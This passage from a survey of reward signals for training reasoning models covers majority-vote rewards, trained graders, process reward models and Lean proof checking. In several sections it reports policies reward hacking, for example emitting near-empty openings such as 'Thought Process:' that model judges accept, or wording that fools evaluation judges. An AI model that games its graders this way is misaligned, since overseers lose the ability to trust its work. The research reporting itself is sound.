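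Gradient errors from wrong votes can shrink relative to the true signal as the batch grows. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of questions. The true gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows nearly in proportion to the number of questions. Going from 256 questions to 1,024 would roughly quadruple the true signal but only double the error. This holds even if most of the votes are wrong, provided the errors stay unrelated.

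To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed a gradient for every response on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, and their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. Vote-based updates matched true-label updates about as closely as that. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, the estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models. (An estimate can exceed 1 by chance, and for one Llama model the confidence interval reaches down to 0.92.)

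In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They either flipped rewards at random or flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every question, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update:

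| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips did not change the direction of the average update, but the shared rule eventually reversed it. Random flips still slow learning, because flipping 30% shrinks the average update by 60%, as *J* predicts.

The same measurements help explain why confidence is a riskier reward than agreement. A confidence reward favors one kind of response on every question, so its errors are similar across questions. The corrected cosine for self-certainty was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B, where response length caused most of the shortfall. On the two Llama models, the cosine was still below 0.8 after Wilson and colleagues controlled for length.

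Training on true labels still worked better than training on votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on identical questions and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of single responses rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Votes therefore produced most of the improvement that true labels did in single responses, but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers.

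That quarter is still evidence against the pure sharpening view. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest-level problems. After 20 steps of vote training, which did not include those problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them. This is nearly three times the rate expected from resampling alone.

### Does cancellation answer the collapse results?

A model's agreement with itself can replace an outside check only in the early part of training. The runs by Wilson et al. lasted 26 steps and covered less than a quarter of their training set, whereas most of the collapses described above took hundreds of steps. He et al. also used majority votes to train Qwen3-4B-Base on different data, and it became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

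For errors to cancel over a whole run, they must also be unrelated from one step to the next. Wilson and colleagues measured this over nine steps. The average cosine similarity between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true gradients and 0.001 for a random reward, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

This small overlap would not cause a collapse by itself. If both cosines stayed constant, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated true signal would settle at about √(0.030/0.400), or 0.27, times the ratio of their sizes at a single step. So for a collapse to happen, either the errors must come to share a direction later in training, or the true signal must weaken. Wilson and colleagues did not study that stage, though they report that the entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply after step 15.

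Errors could come to share a direction if the same behavior earns reward on every question. A model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward, and moving towards that behavior requires a similar change on every question. Short or repetitive responses also earn confidence rewards regardless of the question. The idea of coherent errors fits these failures well, but nobody has yet shown that errors become coherent as a model collapses.

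He and colleagues' model stayed stable through 600 passes over 32 problems but collapsed on larger sets that it revisited far less often. This seems to go against the theory of Wilson and colleagues, who expect errors to build up when training returns to the same questions and recommend fresh and varied ones. He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behavior. GRPO probably also contributes to the stability, because a question stops producing updates once all the responses to it agree, and a small set reaches that point before errors can build up.

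### Random rewards as a control

A model can improve during training even if its reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the policy, may amplify the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too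 small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

It applies directly to TTRL, because the same Qwen model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a benchmark it may have seen. Some other results are harder to dismiss. With TTRL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. In the comparison of voting and self-certainty above, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 3.1% to 9.9% on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release.

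Formatting could explain part of the gain too. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, TTRL cut the average response length of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original responses may have reached it before giving an answer. Separating this effect from better reasoning requires a comparison run that rewards only the answer format, like the one Zhu and Kang used in their test of wrong answer keys.

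Wilson and colleagues included a random reward in their gradient measurements, and its average update had no consistent relation to the true update. This is good evidence that votes carry information. But they took the measurements at a point where clipping has no effect, so the measurements can't rule out the clipping explanation. Their training runs also used only a Qwen model. A convincing study of intrinsic rewards would compare them with random rewards on the same model, then repeat the comparison on another model family and on a benchmark newer than either model.

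### How much outside checking prevents collapse

Many variants try to make the vote more reliable without outside information. *Beyond Majority Voting* weights each vote by the model's confidence in its steps and gives different groups of responses their own labels, which raised Qwen3-8B's average from 58.2% to 62.2%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule answers out. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods that stabilize training in this way can delay a collapse but cannot correct a consistently wrong consensus.

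Even a poor outside check can help. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an external tool checks the responses so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes each round. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses this verifier accepted were correct. Weighting the votes by its output still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the responses it rejected made results worse. In JURY-RL, another method, the check is a formal proof of the majority answer.

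People can also supply true answers for some of the questions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random. On a training set of 17,000 problems, that would still mean finding about 3,400 answers.

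## Can a trained grader stand in for a formal check?

Most reasoning has no formal statement that a proof assistant could check, and a proof in ordinary English has no short answer to compare with a key. Developers often have a second model, the grader, check such work. They can use its verdicts to choose among finished responses or to reward the policy during training. The grader needs to be more reliable when it supplies rewards, because training gives the policy thousands of chances to find its mistakes.

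### Learning from right and wrong solutions

STaR throws away solutions that end in a wrong answer. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept them and trained a grader on both correct and incorrect solutions, while training the generator only on correct ones. They sampled 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds, using LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An answer key labeled the GSM8K solutions, and test cases labeled the MBPP programs.

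In one GSM8K question, Andy walks 50 meters to school, returns home, and then goes to the market, covering 140 meters in all. How far is the market from home? A solution that subtracts both school journeys gets 40, which is correct, and one that subtracts a single journey gets 90. The grader learns from pairs like this through direct preference optimization (DPO). For a correct solution *y*⁺ and an incorrect one *y*⁻, it minimizes

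$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{V(y^+\mid x)}{G(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{V(y^-\mid x)}{G(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *V* is the grader, *G* is a frozen copy of the model *V* started from, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* controls how close *V* stays to *G*. Training raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. The grader scores a new solution by the probability it assigns to that text.

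At test time, V-STaR's grader picked the best of 64 candidate solutions. V-STaR was 6 to 17 points more accurate than earlier self-training and grader methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming. The self-training baselines had only one attempt per problem, which explains part of their gap. But on GSM8K, V-STaR also beat a majority vote among the same number of samples.

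The grader was less useful for training the generator. Hosseini and colleagues let it choose which correct MBPP programs the generator would learn from and found no substantial gain, though they tested this on only one task. The grader was also trained on labels based on answers and tests, so it could learn to favor flawed reasoning that usually gets the right result.

### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that feedback on outcomes alone led to about as many wrong answers on GSM8K as feedback on steps, and needed less labeling. But to get sound steps, they needed either step labels or a learned grader that imitated step labels. Compared with earlier work, their best results cut the rate of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of right answers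 with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

On the harder MATH problems, step labels improved the answers too. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used trained graders to choose among many solutions to each problem. The grader trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the grader trained on outcomes. The researchers did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

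Human step labels are expensive and imperfect. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released, are wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd automated the labeling with Monte Carlo estimation. In this method, a model continues from a given step several times, and the step is scored by how often the model reaches the right answer. These labels still depend on an answer key, and a wrong step gets a good score if the model easily recovers from it.

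*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives one way to turn the estimates into rewards. If *q* is the estimated probability that step *zₜ* is correct, the step earns

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct}\mid x, z_1,\dots,z_t)$$

Using the natural log of each step's probability as its reward gives the policy feedback at every step, but adding up the rewards can favor the wrong solution. Ten steps with a probability of 95% each total −0.51, while one vague step with a probability of 70% earns −0.36, so the policy would gain by skipping steps. PURE, a training method that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts, bases credit on the lowest-scoring step, which would favor the ten-step solution.

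PURE's developers still consider *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns reward without doing the task better, inevitable when a process reward model supplies the only reward, so they add answer-based rewards for some of the data. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Qwen2.5-Math models showed no sign of hacking throughout training, even with a grader trained without step labels as their only reward. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both that grader and a supervised one before training finished.

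In one example of this exploitation, described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain had come from wording. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model scored whole responses. They avoided the problem by using the process reward model only when every response in a group had failed.

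Recent work tends to use step scores alongside an outcome check. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on step scores as the main reward, and *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses them to find the faulty steps in failed attempts.

### Graders that write a critique

A *generative grader* writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. A model can be trained to do this in much the same way that STaR trains a model to solve problems. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare two responses, explain its reasoning, and choose the better one. They then fine-tuned it on the explanations that led to the same choice as the one recorded in a preference dataset.

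This did not help the grader, which chose correctly in 67.4% of held-out comparisons, against 67.8% before training. When Mahan and colleagues instead used DPO on pairs of explanations, one leading to the right choice and one to the wrong choice, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Explanations that led to wrong choices were therefore useful for training, as incorrect solutions were in V-STaR. The DPO-trained graders matched the accuracy of conventional reward models, which output only a score, and did better than them on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

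### DeepSeekMath-V2

Preferring one response to another is much easier than judging whether a long proof is valid. The strongest case that a model can do the latter comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a grader, a second grader to check its critiques, and a prover:

1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of olympiad-style problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The grader learned to list a proof's problems and then predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
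2. A grader can earn that reward by giving the right score for invented reasons. Experts therefore scored the critiques too, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
3. The prover started from the grader's weights. It wrote a proof followed by a critique of that proof, and earned a reward for both.
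4. To label new proofs for further grader training, the developers generated many critiques of each one. A proof got the lowest score that any critique assigned if the meta-verifier confirmed enough critiques with that score. It got 1 if no critique found a confirmed problem, and the developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

After the meta-verifier was added, the average quality of critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. In the last two rounds, automatic labeling replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no error rate.

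Leaving aside a check on format, the prover's reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

*R*ₚᵣₒₒf is the grader's score for the proof, *R*ₛcₒᵣₑ measures how close the prover's own score is to the grader's, and *R*ₘₑₜₐ is the quality of the prover's critique. If a fatal flaw brings the grader's score to 0, the prover gets a reward of 0.24 for scoring the proof accurately and writing a good critique, but nothing if it gives itself full marks. If the proof is worth 0.5, the prover gets 0.62 for an accurate score and a good critique, and at most 0.50 if it gives itself full marks.

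These incentives depend on the grader detecting the flaw. If it wrongly scores a flawed proof as 1, a prover that also gives itself 1 can earn the full reward, while one that correctly gives itself 0 earns only 0.76.

For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of proofs, critiqued each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

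Experts confirmed these scores, so the scores are good evidence that a system trained on a natural-language grader can write valid proofs. They don't show how much of the success came from the reward, since the search was also very large. Repeated checking can catch flaws that a single critique would probably miss, but not flaws that the grader cannot recognize at all. If each critique independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 4% of the time.

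### Successors in 2026

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach at the 2026 olympiad. They trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra largely with the reward design from DeepSeekMath-V2 but dropped the reward for self-critique. Their system used no formal prover or other tools, and during the search it accepted only proofs that received full marks in all 16 judgments.

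Official graders awarded the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Both the system's own graders and a separate jury of models put the total at roughly 32. The difference came entirely from two problems that the officials scored at one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a "shared blind spot" in model-based grading. The error is modest. The models must have given the two proofs about four of a possible 14 points, so they also scored both as far from complete.

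In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller prover with a grader from a different model family. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO, using GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. The grader followed a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem.

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
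|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitating the larger model's proofs produced nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench. IMO-AnswerBench scores are based on final answers, so they do not depend on how a judge grades the proof.

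An experienced evaluator also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with the scores from Gemini 3 Pro, the grader used for evaluation, though these were occasionally a little generous. The evaluator rejected one proof from the 2025 olympiad for an algebraic error and too many gaps. The overall agreement is reassuring, but it does not directly measure how often GPT-OSS-20B rewarded bad proofs in training.

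Commercial laboratories disclose less. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, announced a large set of results on open problems and shared formal Lean versions of many of the proofs, but did not describe how OpenAI had graded proofs in training. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 results. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Readers still depend on people or models to check the informal arguments for results without a certificate.

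### Judges that accept nearly empty responses

Model judges can fail even at comparing a response with a reference answer, which is much easier than grading a proof. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to make this comparison while training a policy. During one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it began to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

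The researchers then gave a range of judges ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five benchmarks. They separately measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary responses:

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Nearly empty responses accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
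| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how it handles unusual ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than the 7-billion-parameter version but accepted five times as many empty responses. OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% on average and 37.3% in the worst case, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% on average and 57.7% in the worst case. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

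Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question itself, finding that the supplied answer was right, and approving that answer instead of the response. The rate also fell on the two benchmarks of more general questions, from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other.

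Having the judge reason first and taking a vote of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Policies do exploit such errors. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty responses.

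A learned grader can err mainly by rejecting correct responses. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

### Which repairs worked during training?

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding 20,000 training examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. Each added example paired the label "incorrect" with the first sentence of a model's solution, which usually restates the task. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty responses and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. According to Gupta and Joshi, this repair has been tested only offline, on fixed responses.

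Li and colleagues tested a repair during training. They searched for tokens that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. A new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a policy that explored differently from those in these runs might still exploit the repaired judges.

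The type of grader may also matter. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned generative grader but not a *discriminative* one, which outputs a score without writing a critique. A written critique is easier for people to inspect, but it evidently does not make a grader harder to exploit.

A grader can also get worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but it suggests that developers should keep measuring a grader on the policy's latest outputs. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses this problem by repeatedly retraining the grader, provided the automatic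 labels stay accurate.

### How independent are the grader and the policy?

DeepSeekMath-V2's prover began as a copy of its grader, and later graders started from a model that combined both roles. The Nemotron system also used related models to write and check proofs. Such a grader still contributes something that a majority vote does not, because it was trained on expert scores and because checking a specific objection is easier than finding it. But the prover and grader share pretraining, so the grader may well miss the same errors as the prover.

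*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* argues that the grader should come from a different model family than the policy, because a policy can exploit its own self-consistency more easily than another family's biases. Some weaknesses do vary by family. Li and colleagues found that adding realistic tokens to a response fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, but Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

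Different families also make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of *n* judges has errors with correlation *ρ*, a standard formula for the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between judges' errors (*ρ*) is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.3. In one study, methods that weight judges by how their errors overlap beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used these methods in reinforcement learning.

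Exploits can also carry over from one judge to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. The policies' win rate on a creative-writing benchmark reached 89.6%. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not exploited the first.

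None of these studies trained the same policy against a grader from its own model family and one from another family, with all else equal, so the benefit of changing families remains unmeasured. People provide a more independent check. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), each proof from the 2026 olympiad was audited by a model other than the one that wrote it, and three past medalists reviewed the audits. The proofs were graded only after they were finished, so the systems could not optimize against the grades.

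A trained grader can give a useful training signal in place of a formal check, but it cannot give the same guarantee. Some systems combine the two. *Magenta* (2026) requires a proof to pass Lean and then has a model judge whether the formal proof covers the whole informal solution.

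## How does a proof checker supply a training reward?

A proof assistant can reward a proof without an answer key or a trained grader, provided that the policy writes in a formal language. Each statement in such a language has one exact meaning. Here is a small theorem with its proof in Lean:

```
theorem swap_parts : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
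```

The first line is the *statement*: for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then so does "Q and P". The other lines are *tactics*, commands that each advance the proof. Between tactics, Lean displays the *proof state*, which lists the available facts and the goals that remain:

| After this line | Available facts | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | none | the whole theorem |
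| `intro P Q h` | `h`, which says that P and Q both hold | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | `h` | Q and P, as two separate goals |
| `exact h.2` | `h` | P |
| `exact h.1` | `h` | none |

The tactics build a *proof term*, a data structure that records the complete argument. Here it amounts to a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in reverse order. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use the same theorem as an example in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, their paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. The kernel checks only the finished term. A tactic can therefore be complicated and even have bugs, because the kernel would reject any faulty term it produced.

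If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions in the statement and Lean's axioms, however the policy found the proof. The policy might have tried tactics at random until something worked, and the result would still be a valid argument. A random guess that matches an answer key comes with no argument at all. For the formal proof itself, the chance that unsound reasoning passes the check (*g* in the earlier formula) is zero, as long as the statement means what its author intended and the kernel has no bugs. (People did find some in 2026, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*.)

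Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a training system has to reject any attempt that relies on it. AlphaProof rejects these attempts, then rechecks each finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirms that it uses only Lean's three commonly accepted axioms.

### From expert iteration to AlphaProof

Training on proofs that the kernel accepts is much like STaR with a stricter filter. The usual form, *expert iteration*, goes as follows:

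1. Collect formal statements, with or without known proofs.
2. Have the policy search for a proof of each one.
3. Keep the proofs that the kernel accepts.
4. Train the policy on them.
5. Search again with the improved policy, which can now reach harder statements.

The starting point was Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f, from 2020. According to *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024), they trained a language model on pairs of proof states and next tactics, then searched for new proofs by repeatedly extending the most promising unfinished one. In 2022, Polu and colleagues added expert iteration and a curriculum of statements. With one search per problem, their model's score on miniF2F, a set of formalized high-school competition problems, rose from 24.6% to 29.6%. Hubert and colleagues give 36.6% as its best result.

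AlphaProof works on a much larger scale. Its network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the proof state as input and outputs a set of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search uses both to decide which partial proofs to extend. The estimate is learned, like a trained grader's score, but its mistakes only waste search time because the kernel still checks every finished proof.

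The network first learned from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. Reinforcement learning then needed far more formal statements than people had written. Hubert and colleagues trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into formal statements, a process called *autoformalization*. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. Autoformalization took roughly 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning.

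Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems on its first try. But a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical claim, so AlphaProof can learn from it. The system picks at random whether to prove or disprove each statement. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, and the kernel checks it in the same way. A false statement can produce valid training data, though it may teach the model little about the original problem.

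A scheduler handles step 5. It prioritizes statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those that AlphaProof always or never solves. It also allows more search for statements that recent attempts failed to settle. As in STaR, failed attempts contribute nothing to the updates. Each training batch is 90% AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% human proofs from Mathlib.

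Scores on problems outside the training set rose steadily during this phase. The final model solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more search. This is good evidence that the policy itself improved.

### When every attempt fails

The kernel gives one verdict on a whole proof, so a hard theorem may never produce a reward. If a proof needs 20 tactics and the policy picks each one correctly 80% of the time, only about one attempt in 87 will succeed. Real proofs can be much longer. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists one competition solution with 1,701 tactics.

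Splitting the theorem into subgoals greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the 20 steps form two independent halves, an attempt at either half succeeds about one time in nine, and the system can keep a proof of one half while it searches for the other. Proving both halves takes about 19 half-length attempts on average, instead of 87 full-length ones.

In the example above, `constructor` splits the goal in this way. AlphaProof's search treats the resulting subgoals as separate problems and favors the one that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them. Its reward also encourages useful splits. Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, but when a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. Dividing 12 steps of work into six and six therefore lowers the reward by six points, compared with ten for a division into two and ten.

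Another remedy is to train on easier variants of the problem. When ordinary search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof uses a language model to generate hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. It then runs reinforcement learning again on these variants and the original theorem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL. Unlike TTRL, a method of the same name that bases its reward on majority votes, AlphaProof gets its reward from Lean.

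| AlphaProof's computation per problem | Past olympiad problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems held out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The gains were large, but the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the one in the second. The gains were also uneven. On the olympiad problems, the final system solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

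Experts translated the 2024 olympiad's five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, and a formal statement has to include the answer. So another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A wrong answer took some search time but could not earn credit.

AlphaProof proved three of the five, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of test-time RL on each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

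### Rewards for individual tactics

Lean reports which tactic failed, so it can also supply a process reward without human labels or a trained grader. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) added such a reward to GRPO. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.10. Later tactics count as errors because they build on an invalid step.

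The method then subtracts the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepted and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the command, so it largely determines what the tactic does. For groups of eight proofs, the totals at those tokens are:

| Position of the tactic | Two of eight proofs accepted | None accepted |
|---|---|---|
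| In an accepted proof | +2.48 | – |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| In a rejected proof, at or after the first error | −0.93 | −0.10 |

When no proof succeeds, the policy learns nothing from ordinary GRPO. With Kim and Yun's reward, it still learns to avoid faulty tactics more strongly than valid ones. But valid tactics in failed proofs also get a small penalty, so the reward cannot guide the policy towards a proof it has never found. A tactic that Lean accepts is a valid step, but it may not help complete the proof.

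Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and allowed it 64 attempts per test problem. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate-level theorems.

| Training reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with equal penalties for valid and faulty tactics | 58.7% | 18.1% |

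The model trained with the combined rewards had the best miniF2F score, but it solved only about six more of the 244 problems than the starting model. A second prover scored 57.8% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the whole-proof reward alone, a difference within the noise.

The last row suggests that Lean's information about errors explains only part of the improvement. With equal penalties, the reward no longer shows where a failed proof went wrong, yet the miniF2F score fell by half a point. Much of the benefit may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. When Kim and Yun spread the same reward over all of a tactic's tokens, the score was 57.8%. Lean's error reports seem to have mattered more on ProofNet, where equal penalties lowered the score by 0.9 points, but that is a difference of about two problems.

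Time limits can also turn a correct proof into a false negative. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5 to 30 seconds per proof. The 5-second limit worked worst because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it, and 15 seconds worked best overall. A limit of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30 seconds, perhaps because the shorter limits favored short proofs, which are less likely to contain errors.

Slow checks also delay training. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trained a model that predicts Lean's verdicts with 87.8% accuracy. Combining its predictions with completed Lean checks cut the time per GRPO step by about 31% and left the prover's single-attempt score on miniF2F nearly unchanged. However, the predictor can make errors that Lean's kernel cannot.

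### Adding informal thoughts to formal proofs

A formal proof records each step but usually not the reason for choosing it. In Lean-STaR, the model writes a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic, so the training data depends on both the model's own rationales and Lean's proof checks.

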